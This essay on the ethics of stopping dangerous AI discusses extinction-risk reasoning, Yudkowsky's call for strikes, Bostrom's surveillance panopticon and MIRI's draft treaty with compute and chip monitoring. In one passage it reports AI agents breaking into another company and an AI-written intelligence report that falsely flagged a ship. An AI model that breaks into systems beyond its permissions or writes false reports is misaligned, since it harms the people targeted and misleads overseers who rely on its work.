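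| Cut in AI risk (*d*) | Net fall in the chance of ruin | Lexical rule | Expected deaths from AI averted | Expected deaths from war | Counting people alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.95 points | For | 1.6 billion | 100 million | For |
| 1% | 0.95 points | For | 80 million | 100 million | Against |
| 0.06% | 0.01 points | For | 4.8 million | 100 million | Against |

When the policy cuts the risk by 20 percentage points, premise 1 doesn't change the answer, because counting the people alive leads to the same one. The premise matters when the benefit is small. In the bottom row, following the lexical rule means accepting a 5% chance of a war that kills 2 billion people to lower the chance of ruin by one in ten thousand. Critics have results like this in mind when they say that fear of extinction can justify almost anything.

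But giving up premise 1 does not always avoid such results. Suppose extinction counts as worse than 8 billion deaths because it also prevents future lives. With *d* at 1%, the policy passes once extinction is as bad as about 10 billion deaths. With *d* at 0.06%, extinction has to be as bad as 960 billion deaths, or 120 times the present population. Anyone who gives full weight to Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives would therefore approve the policy in all three rows without believing in lexical priority.

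The table doesn't contain enough information to apply the constraint theories. If the strike involves something absolutely forbidden, no value of *d* can justify it. A threshold deontologist might well approve the policy in the top row, would probably reject it in the bottom row, and could argue either way about the middle one.

### How many people a nuclear war would kill

Vice wrote that a nuclear exchange between the United States and China would kill billions of people and starve billions more, but gave no source. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Most would starve, because soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight, and harvests would fail around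 the world. The explosions themselves would kill far fewer, about 360 million in the American-Russian case.

Scientists disagree about how much of the soot would rise high enough to cool the planet. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory modeled a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less would. The disagreement greatly affects how much the strike policy must cut the risk of AI ruin before a government that counts only living people should favor it. The cut must be more than about 0.2% if *D* is 360 million, and more than about 3% if *D* is 5 billion.

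The lexical rule ignores *D*. Under this rule, a war that killed 5 billion people would count no more than one that killed 360 million if humanity were equally likely to recover from both.

### Ruin caused by the remedy

Someone who gives ruin absolute priority still has a strong reason to fear war. If the chance that a nuclear war amounted to ruin were 10% instead of 1%, the risk of war in the example would add 0.5 percentage points to the total chance of ruin, and the lexical rule would reject the policy in the bottom row. If the chance of war were also 50% instead of 5%, it would add 5 percentage points, and the rule would reject the policy in the middle row as well.

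A nuclear war seems unlikely to kill everyone, even on the worst estimates of famine, but ruin includes more than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The precipice* also counts a collapse of civilization from which humanity never recovers and a dystopia from which it never escapes. A defender of the strike policy therefore has to weigh the risk of a war that leaves survivors with no prospect of rebuilding, and the risk that the system for enforcing a ban on AI becomes a permanent tyranny.

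These probabilities are all guesses. To estimate *d*, a government would need to know how dangerous AI is, whether a strike would stop the project or only delay it, and what the country would do next. Informed people put the danger alone anywhere from about 1% to near certainty. The lexical rule is especially sensitive to small errors in *d*. In the example, it favors the policy if *d* is 0.06% but rejects it if *d* is 0.04%, and nobody can estimate the effect of an airstrike that precisely. If the government counts living people instead, the same error changes the total by 1.6 million expected deaths, which is small beside the 100 million expected from war.

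### Whether Yudkowsky's ranking is lexical

Ranking extinction as worse than nuclear war does not require giving it lexical priority. A finite scale can produce the same ranking, since 8 billion deaths are worse than 5 billion. Yudkowsky would be committed to lexical priority if he thought that even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction justified a nuclear war, but he did not write that. He asked nuclear states to accept "some risk" of an exchange, which fits ordinary weighing of one risk against another.

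Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger explains most of his conclusions. Suppose a strike lowers the chance of extinction by 90 percentage points. It would save 7.2 billion of the people now alive on average, so it would be worth making even if it were certain to start a war that killed 5 billion. This is probably why he could write in his addendum that governments would not let Russia build its cluster even if Russia were sure to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Someone who shares his values but thinks the danger is much smaller can still be horrified by the policy.

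The best evidence that Yudkowsky holds something like premise 1 is a 2023 tweet. Someone asked him how many people "are allowed to die to prevent AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as humans across the board). He replied that there should be more than enough survivors living near one another to form "a viable reproductive population", and that they would need a lasting supply of food. As long as that was true, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the tweet, reportedly because he worried that some people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike.

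It is fair to conclude from the tweet that Yudkowsky would accept the deaths of most people alive if preventing AGI required it. The only limit he gives is the number of people humanity needs to recover. He does not propose a first strike or any other attack in the tweet.

Even this does not quite amount to lexical priority. Only about 8 billion people are alive, so anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than 8 billion deaths, for instance because it also prevents all future lives, would give the same answer. The question also concerned preventing AGI altogether, and Yudkowsky expects AGI built under current conditions to kill everyone. To find out whether he accepts premise 1, somebody would have to ask how many deaths he would accept to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. His mention of the stars suggests that he was thinking of humanity's long future as well as the survivors.

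In an online argument about the tweet, one defender pointed out that nuclear deterrence already depends on states being willing to suffer devastation to stop an enemy from winning. A critic replied that threatening devastation to prevent something is different from preferring the devastation if it comes to that. The critic is right about the difference, and Yudkowsky's reply does seem to express a preference. The critic agreed that nuclear devastation would be better than certain extinction but disputed premise 2, because they thought nobody had given good enough reasons to believe extinction was certain.

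### Singer, Torres and their critics

Singer credits Émile P. Torres (then publishing as Phil Torres) with the worry that a focus on extinction can justify almost anything. Singer was responding to Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, who had suggested that decisions made this century could determine whether humanity's descendants fill the galaxy for tens of billions of years. A famine or a war can seem minor compared with a future of that size.

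Singer compares this with the Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" and Marx's vision of communism. Both movements believed that the future at stake was immense, though neither used anything like the lexical rule, so Singer's warning applies just as much to people who give extinction a huge but finite weight. The warning is about how people behave once they believe such things, and it would still be a reasonable worry if premise 1 were false.

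One reader of Singer's essay replied that a view can be dangerous without being false, and that if longtermism is true but likely to inspire crimes, its supporters should keep believing it but present it carefully. Another argued that any philosophy that ranks problems by importance could be used to justify atrocities, and that what matters is whether its followers condemn violence. This reader had not seen any prominent extinction-risk researcher publicly recommend violence. That claim, made in October 2021, would have been harder to make after March 2023, even though Yudkowsky wanted governments to carry out the strikes.

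Another reply was that if rich countries committed a moral atrocity by failing to intervene in the Rwandan genocide, then avoiding force does not guarantee innocence. This is a good answer to anyone who treats inaction as automatically safe. But the killing in Rwanda was plainly happening, whereas a government that bombs a data center would be acting on a prediction.

One reader doubted that the measures Singer recommends, such as poverty relief, would lower extinction risk as much as AI safety research would. Singer's advice appeals to someone unsure about the danger, because the money does some good whether or not the danger is real. It gives little guidance to a government that thinks a particular training run has a 20% chance of killing everyone.

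*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* argues that Torres misrepresents the view. Bostrom's writings give some support to both sides. In "Astronomical Waste", as *Beyond Existential Risk* recalls, he wrote that for one kind of utilitarian, minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed *maxipok*, the principle of maximizing the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. But he described it as a useful rule of thumb, and it applies only "when pursuing the impartial good", which leaves room for other moral reasons, such as promises and rights. Unlike the lexical rule, a rule of thumb allows exceptions, so maxipok does not commit Bostrom to premise 1, though it also does not specify when to make an exception.

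*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects maxipok even as a guide for people who care above all about the long-term future. In its example, terrorists can make biological weapons capable of killing everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would make civilization 5% less valuable at every future time. Compared with a future in which humanity is sure to survive in freedom, the future is worth 99% as much on average without the world government and 95% as much with it. The world government is therefore the worse choice, although both maxipok and the lexical rule recommend it.

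This is a stronger objection to premise 1 than the historical comparisons, because it appeals to the same long future that makes extinction seem so important. But it depends on the loss being permanent without being ruinous. Maxipok would work well if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, since avoiding catastrophe would then be almost all that mattered. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that such a split is unlikely. A world under a permanent dictator, for example, could fall almost anywhere between the extremes, depending on what the dictator wanted.

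Ord responds to the worry about ends and means with advice on how people should behave. In *The precipice*, he warns that when something immensely important is at stake and others are slow to act, people can feel entitled to do whatever it takes. He tells them never to give in to this temptation, partly because one person who acts without integrity could damage the whole cause. He also discussed integrity and the dangers of maximizing in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. His warning clearly rules out fraud or sabotage by someone who has decided to save the world alone. It offers less guidance on a government that openly enforces a treaty by force, since that government could act with complete integrity and still make a terrible mistake.

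Torres now wants AI stopped too. In *AI Almost Started World War III with China*, published in October, Torres (2026) writes that it is "past time to shut them all down, now". Torres fears extinction, even from a superintelligence that its makers consider safe, but most of the article is about harm AI has already done or nearly done. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Companies are using AI to compile detailed profiles of ordinary people. An intelligence report partly written by AI falsely described a Chinese ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and armed American forces were preparing to board it. Someone can want AI shut down for reasons like these without thinking that extinction outranks every other harm.

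The incident with the ship also complicates the strike example. There, *r* should be the policy's net effect on the chance of war. If AI systems themselves make war between nuclear powers more likely, a ban removes some of that danger, even if enforcing it creates more.

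## Worldwide surveillance as a means of prevention

A government that wants to prevent ruin without going to war could try to watch everyone able to cause it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked when such surveillance might be necessary. The paper is about dangerous technology in general and mentions AI only briefly, but critics routinely target it because it describes a system that would film nearly every person on Earth around the clock.

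### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back once drawn.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. A government could have closed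 the physics departments, but some of the students it sent home would have worked out why. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to destroy a city, but a large population would still contain enough of them to destroy hundreds of cities.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* generalizes from this example. It holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three features:

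- States cannot watch and stop people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Both are well short of ruin, so his argument does not need lexical priority. Someone who weighs deaths in the ordinary way could also accept a great deal of policing to save a billion lives.

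He describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

- *Easy nukes*: mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can bring it about.
- *Safe first strike*: states or other powerful actors gain a strong incentive to do something devastating, for example because whoever attacks first would escape retaliation.
- *Worse global warming*: a great many people each have a reason to do slight damage, and the total is catastrophic.
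- *Surprising strangelets*: a technology has a hidden danger, and even a well-coordinated world goes ahead with it. The name comes from a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet.

In a note, Bostrom groups a race to build superintelligence with the safe first strike, because a developer might launch an unsafe system for fear that a more reckless rival would launch one first. In such a race, a government has to watch only a few companies and states. If better algorithms ever let people build a superintelligence at home, AI would be more like easy nukes, but worse in that even an ambitious hobbyist who expected everything to go well could end the world, not only someone who wanted destruction.

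### From policing to the panopticon

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world. Governments could restrict technology, change what people want, police their own populations far more effectively, or create strong global governance.

Bostrom thinks the first two have limited promise. He considers stopping all invention so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Slowing particular technologies and speeding up protective ones makes sense, but it's no lasting solution if attack stays easier than defense. Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Nobody knows whether the next dangerous invention will need one malicious user or thousands to cause devastation, so he guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would reduce the danger from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%.

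The remaining options are preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing would have to catch almost everyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, including people whom no punishment would deter. It would do little to stop states from attacking one another, so Bostrom adds a global authority able to settle the most dangerous disputes. Some threats would require both, since a single country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone else.

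To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon", named after an old prison design in which one guard could see every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to AI programs, which classify what the wearer is doing. If the programs detect something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can ask for an explanation or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name on purpose.

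He calculates that a system costing about $140 per person per year could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. At today's population, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks falling hardware costs might soon make the $140 price possible, but he does not estimate what the system would have cost in 2019. At that price, he thinks it would probably save money overall by preventing so much ordinary crime.

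### What Bostrom endorses

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one early reader called the panopticon an extreme hypothetical but warned that people would report it as a policy recommendation. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the same forum, did something like this when it referred to "Bostrom's plan" as a one-size-fits-all antidote. When a commenter objected, the essay's author admitted to sloppy language and agreed that Bostrom had argued only *pro tanto*, meaning that he had given a reason for surveillance that other reasons might outweigh.

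Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He claims that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many kinds of danger, and that this counts in their favor roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether they would be good overall. He suggests starting with smaller steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and better tracking of their equipment.

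Still, the critics have a real concern. Bostrom argues that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. A government might therefore have to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and concedes that it is risky even if nobody intends to activate it. He hopes safeguards could reduce the risk, such as requiring several independent bodies to give permission before the system could run. But he also writes that some added risk of totalitarianism "might be worth accepting". He even says that, considering the hypothesis alone, it would be satisfactory in theory if one superpower became strong enough to impose protection on everyone else.

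### What an AI ban would have to watch

Preventing superintelligence does not at present require a camera around every neck. As long as training takes thousands of specialized chips, inspectors can do most of their work at chip factories and data centers. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI and want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, gives a detailed picture of what that would involve. Its main limits, with training measured in total operations, are:

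| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned |
| Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No oversight |
| Clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

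Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect very few individuals. With that many chips, a developer would need about a week to reach the monitored level of training and two years to reach the banned level. The banned level is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

Monitoring inside the declared facilities would be thorough. Companies could keep their chips, but inspectors might install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some computations to check that the operator had described them honestly. Before a training run in the monitored range, a developer would have to show inspectors all the code and data. Some of that data could be medical or banking records, so even this monitoring can affect people who have never trained an AI. But a government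 would learn almost nothing from it about what most people say at home or whom they meet.

The research rules are more intrusive, because they apply to people and ideas. The draft restricts designs for better AI chips, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Researchers could not publish or teach anything on the prohibited list, and nobody could fund it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organizations. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

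This has some precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether that rule was constitutional.

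The amount of surveillance needed depends on how many people the research rules would cover. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 researchers, and about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. If governments worried about everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI, the number could reach tens of millions. Governments could track 5,000 specialists under rules like those for weapons scientists, but they would need a surveillance state to track tens of millions of people.

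The draft does not provide for monitoring private homes. Scher and colleagues write that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable.

### Why the limits would have to fall

They raise the subject of home computers because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a system takes *C* operations to train today, then after *n* years an equally capable one takes only

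*C* / 3<sup>*n*</sup>.

To keep blocking the same systems, a government would have to lower its limits just as quickly. If a cluster of 16 H100s is the right limit now, the limit would have to be about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a fifth of a single H100 after four years, which is roughly the power of a high-end gaming graphics card. The ceiling on training would also have to fall, because a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today could be trained within the draft's ceiling in a little over four years.

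Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's methods.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but see it as the only way to avoid this outcome. In effect, they would rather monitor several thousand specialists now than everyone's computers later. That is a sensible choice if it works, but a small group using ordinary computers would be hard to detect, and some progress would probably continue despite the ban.

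The draft could also gain more time by letting governments cap the production of AI chips and by protecting whistleblowers who report secret projects. Inspectors might eventually be able to check chips remotely using controls built into them. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that reasonably secure versions of such chips would take two to five years to develop. These measures would not help much if someone found a way to train a dangerous system on machines that people already own.

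Existing models are also harder to police, because inspectors can check that nobody is training a new AI more easily than they can check what people are doing with an old one. If an existing model could do advanced AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what users asked of it, which is much more invasive than checking for new training. In August 2025 the MIRI team thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, so that judgment may be out of date.

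Whether surveillance is necessary therefore depends on what hardware dangerous training requires. As long as it requires a data center, the case for the panopticon fails at premise 4 (that no milder measure would work as well), because inspecting chips would work with far less harm. If a gaming computer were enough, inspecting chips would no longer work, and governments would have to choose between monitoring homes and abandoning the ban. This is one of the better arguments for starting a halt early, while chip inspection is still sufficient.

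### Tyranny as a form of ruin

A surveillance state could itself cause ruin, since ruin includes a dystopia from which humanity never escapes. Tyrannies have often fallen because their subjects organized in secret, and a government that saw every meeting could prevent that. Bostrom acknowledges that it could be "game over for political progress" if a sufficiently bad ideology captured a world government.

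This matters for premise 3, that the measure lowers the total chance of ruin. Suppose a worldwide panopticon cut the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points but had a 10% chance of turning into a permanent tyranny. It would increase the total chance of ruin, and even someone who gave ruin absolute priority ought to reject it. Inspecting data centers is much easier to defend, since records of chip use would do little to help a secret police. It still carries a risk, because the draft allows for chips that the agreement's governing council could disable remotely, which would give the council's members power over any country that relied on those chips.

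Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny. They think as few as one to ten people could control an obedient superintelligence, which might give them unrivaled economic and military power. This is a strong argument for inspecting chips but a much weaker one for the panopticon, because anyone who fears rule by ten people should also fear giving a government the means to watch everybody.

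Bostrom instead suggests that a careful surveillance project, begun in calm times, might prevent a more dangerous one that a government would otherwise start in a crisis. That is possible, but a frightened government might also take over the careful system and remove its safeguards.

### Emergency powers and the fear of catastrophe

Luke Kemp, a catastrophic risk researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that governments tend to seize sweeping powers in a crisis and are slow to give them up. The United States declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and presidents were still renewing it more than twenty years later. One emergency can also make the next easier to declare. The Regulatory Review's *What Makes an Emergency?* cites Senator Marco Rubio's warning that if border security was the emergency today, tomorrow it might be climate change.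 Rubio was speaking about declaring an emergency to build a border wall, as President Trump did in 2019.

The draft agreement contains a partial safeguard. The head of its technical agency could tighten some limits immediately, but the changes would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved them. But the agreement itself has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect the halt might have to last for decades. An agreement that lasts that long should be judged as a permanent institution. Some permanent inspectorates do stay within their mandates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years without acquiring general powers over the countries it visits.

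The investor Peter Thiel suspects that fear of catastrophe could bring a world state to power. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he said that the Antichrist would take over by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk. In secular terms, the worry is that frightened people will obey anyone who promises safety. That is plausible, but it is not evidence that AI is safe, because a would-be ruler could exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one. Mass surveillance also does not depend on a world state. Douthat suggested to Thiel that the ruler he described might well use tools like those of Palantir, the data-analysis company Thiel co-founded, which works for military and intelligence agencies.

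### Defensive technology and thin evidence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather make attacks harder than watch everyone who might attempt one. In a 2023 essay he called for faster progress on technology that favors defense, such as vaccines, air filtration and more secure software. Air filtration protects people from a pandemic without surveillance, and it is worth having even if AI never becomes dangerous.

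Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They expect some attacks, perhaps biological ones, to remain much cheaper than the defenses against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI may for a time be able to attack computer systems that nobody has yet secured. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody had thought to defend against.

Buterin seems to accept part of this. In early 2025 he suggested, as a fallback, that industrial AI chips could require weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running. The permission would apply to every chip or to none, so nobody could use it to switch off only a rival's chips. Such a system would let governments stop AI development without watching individual people.

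The philosopher David Thorstad objects that the vulnerable world hypothesis has too little support. Many of Bostrom's examples are hypothetical, such as nuclear weapons that are easy to make or a far more sensitive climate. They show that a black ball is conceivable but provide little evidence about whether one exists. Bostrom ties the strength of his case for surveillance to the probability of the hypothesis, so a lack of evidence for the hypothesis also weakens that case.

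It does less to weaken the case for controlling AI, which rests on arguments about a single technology and could be sound even if no other technology would devastate civilization. For the same reason, believing that AI threatens everyone is not in itself a reason to want general surveillance against every possible invention.

### Whether a narrow mandate would stay narrow

*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a 2026 essay, accepts that slowing AI may require a global agency but argues that the agency should do nothing else. Its model is the IAEA, which can impose rules on smaller countries. The essay argues that if campaigners used the IAEA to promote feminism or gay rights in Iran, the agency would lose its credibility and Iran would get nuclear weapons. Its cautionary example is the American federal government, which started with defense and economic integration and,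 according to the essay, used the Great Depression as a pretext to expand into health, education and welfare. Many people support those programs, including Social Security, but they can still agree that agencies tend to grow.

The essay also proposes testing whether people really believe a global AI treaty is urgent by asking if they would abolish some other central agency in return. This is not a good test, because whether a country has a pension agency, for example, has no bearing on how dangerous AI is, and abolishing that agency would not stop an AI inspectorate from expanding.

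The larger problem is that an agency with a narrow purpose can still need very broad powers. Bostrom's argument supports surveillance only to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, but the cameras would record everything else too, and a later government could use them for other purposes. An AI agency could end up in much the same position if its one task came to require watching home computers.

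The draft agreement leaves several ways for the agency's mandate to widen. MIRI writes in its commentary that its definition of AI may be too broad. The agency could lower the limit on chip clusters with the council's approval, and it could extend the research restrictions to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. These changes would serve the agreement's original purpose, but the suggested conditions for ending the halt go beyond it. Scher and colleagues write that world leaders may also want to deal first with unemployment, misuse of AI and the concentration of power. The agency could then keep its powers until governments had dealt with those problems, and its mandate would no longer be narrow.

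Governments could prevent some of this by limiting the agency's methods as well as its purpose. A treaty could forbid it to inspect homes or read private messages, require it to delete unrelated data, and set a minimum size for the clusters it monitors that only a new treaty could lower. The size limit would do the most to protect ordinary people, but it would be the hardest to keep. If a home computer became powerful enough to train a superintelligence, the agency would not be allowed to monitor it, and anyone who believed that ruin is worse than every other harm would demand that the limit be changed.

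## Treaties imposed on countries that refuse to join

An AI inspectorate can enter only the countries that let it in, so a country that never signed the treaty could turn the inspectors away and train whatever AI systems it liked. Defenders of a worldwide ban must therefore explain who may stop such a country and by what right, which is the question of legitimacy in premise 5.

The treaty's members can't leave alone the countries that refuse to join. If the United States stopped by itself, Scher and colleagues estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably reach the same point in a couple of years.

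Getting every country to sign a treaty is hard even when each one is likely to. Suppose 20 countries could build a superintelligence and each has a 95% chance of signing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 sign is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. In practice, countries would influence one another, and many would follow if the United States and China led. But if the plan needs every signature, any one country can still defeat it by refusing to sign.

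### What international law allows

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. Consent given under economic pressure still counts, but a treaty is void if a state signed it because of an unlawful threat of force. A country's signature would therefore have no legal effect if a coalition obtained it by unlawfully threatening to bomb the country.

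Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to use or threaten force against other states. There are two main exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Chapter VII lets the Security Council order sanctions and authorize military action if it decides that a situation threatens international peace.

Training an AI is not an armed attack, which is what Article 51 of the UN Charter requires for self-defense. Some governments and lawyers read the article as covering an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer would extend it to an unfinished AI that might kill people once it is built. The Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor. Article 2(4) also covers threats, so a coalition would probably break the law just by announcing that it would bomb non-signatories, which is the kind of clear warning Yudkowsky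 wanted governments to give. The coalition could not avoid the problem by authorizing strikes in its own treaty, because under Article 103 the Charter overrides any conflicting agreement.

The Security Council offers a lawful way to bind countries outside a treaty. All UN members have promised to carry out its decisions, including states that have signed nothing about AI. In 2004 it required every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. Two years later it imposed sanctions on North Korea for a nuclear test, although North Korea had already announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Those countries had consented only by joining the UN.

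But any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto such a decision, even one directed at itself. These five include the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence. The Council could authorize a strike on a data center in North Korea if none of the five objected, but it could not authorize a strike on one in Russia against Russia's will, which is the case Yudkowsky imagined in 2023.

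A veto makes an attack unlawful but does not physically prevent it. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's approval, to stop atrocities in Kosovo, and an independent commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate. Anyone who would bomb a Russian data center over a Russian veto would likewise have to show that breaking the law was justified.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is the most detailed attempt to cover countries that refuse to join. Its members would promise not to build superintelligence, to prevent anyone in their territory from building it, and to assist, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" against outsiders who try.

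The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Any unauthorized training above the treaty's limits counts as an attempt to build one, so enforcement does not require proof that the system could do this. The rule would cover even a country that reproduced DeepSeek-R1.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, so each would have a veto. Other countries could join the treaty, and powerful ones might later get a seat on the council. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries that stayed out, though those countries could still rent monitored computing power. Scher and colleagues expect that most governments would sign once they understood the danger, and that security guarantees, access to chips and, if necessary, sanctions would persuade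 reluctant governments to join.

If a country inside or outside the treaty went ahead anyway, members would normally begin with measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed, they could take "Protective Actions": sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, or military strikes on AI hardware. Under the draft, force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, although a member may skip the earlier steps in an emergency. The attacker must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

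These limits improve considerably on the few sentences in Yudkowsky's TIME essay. Their weakness is that any member may judge for itself that the evidence is credible and attack without a vote. The Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards, and because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

The draft's legal basis is also weak. It cites Article 51 and adds that self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions", which goes well beyond the article's wording. Its commentary cites Chapter VII, but that chapter empowers the Security Council, not individual states. The commentary also lists precedents such as the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These show that governments take such actions but don't establish whether the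 actions were legal.

### How the draft differs from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Scher and colleagues model much of their draft on the NPT, which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. Compared with the NPT, the draft looks fairer in one respect and much harsher in several others.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI's draft |
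|---|---|---|
| Who may have the forbidden technology | Five nuclear states | Nobody |
| Countries outside the treaty | Owe nothing under it, but face export controls | Normally cannot buy AI chips and may face attack |
| Amendments | Bind only members that ratify them | Take effect when the Executive Council agrees |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and removal or disabling of large chip clusters |
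| Military force | No provision | Last resort |

Many governments resent the NPT because it lets five countries keep the weapons it denies to everyone else, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. Under the draft, the United States and China would have to stop too, but they would also control the rules. Other members could recommend amendments, which the council would have to consider but could reject. A country might therefore become bound by rules it had not agreed to when it joined. If it then withdrew, it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and members could still attack it if it started a forbidden project.

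Taiwan is an especially awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. China could then veto decisions of the body overseeing Taiwan's most valuable industry, while Taiwan would have no seat on it.

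The NPT addressed weapons that already existed, and it has lasted despite several failures. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI treaty could not survive even one failure, because a single superintelligence might kill everyone. That explains why their draft is much stricter, but it also makes the NPT's long record weak evidence that their treaty would work.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent is an American proposal from March 1946 for an international authority that would own every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. It came from a committee led by the State Department official Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. The plan would have let countries do only harmless work, under license. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, this would have made cheating easy to recognize. Merely having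 a national enrichment plant would have been a violation, so inspectors would not have had to work out what it was for. MIRI's presumption about unauthorized training works in the same way.

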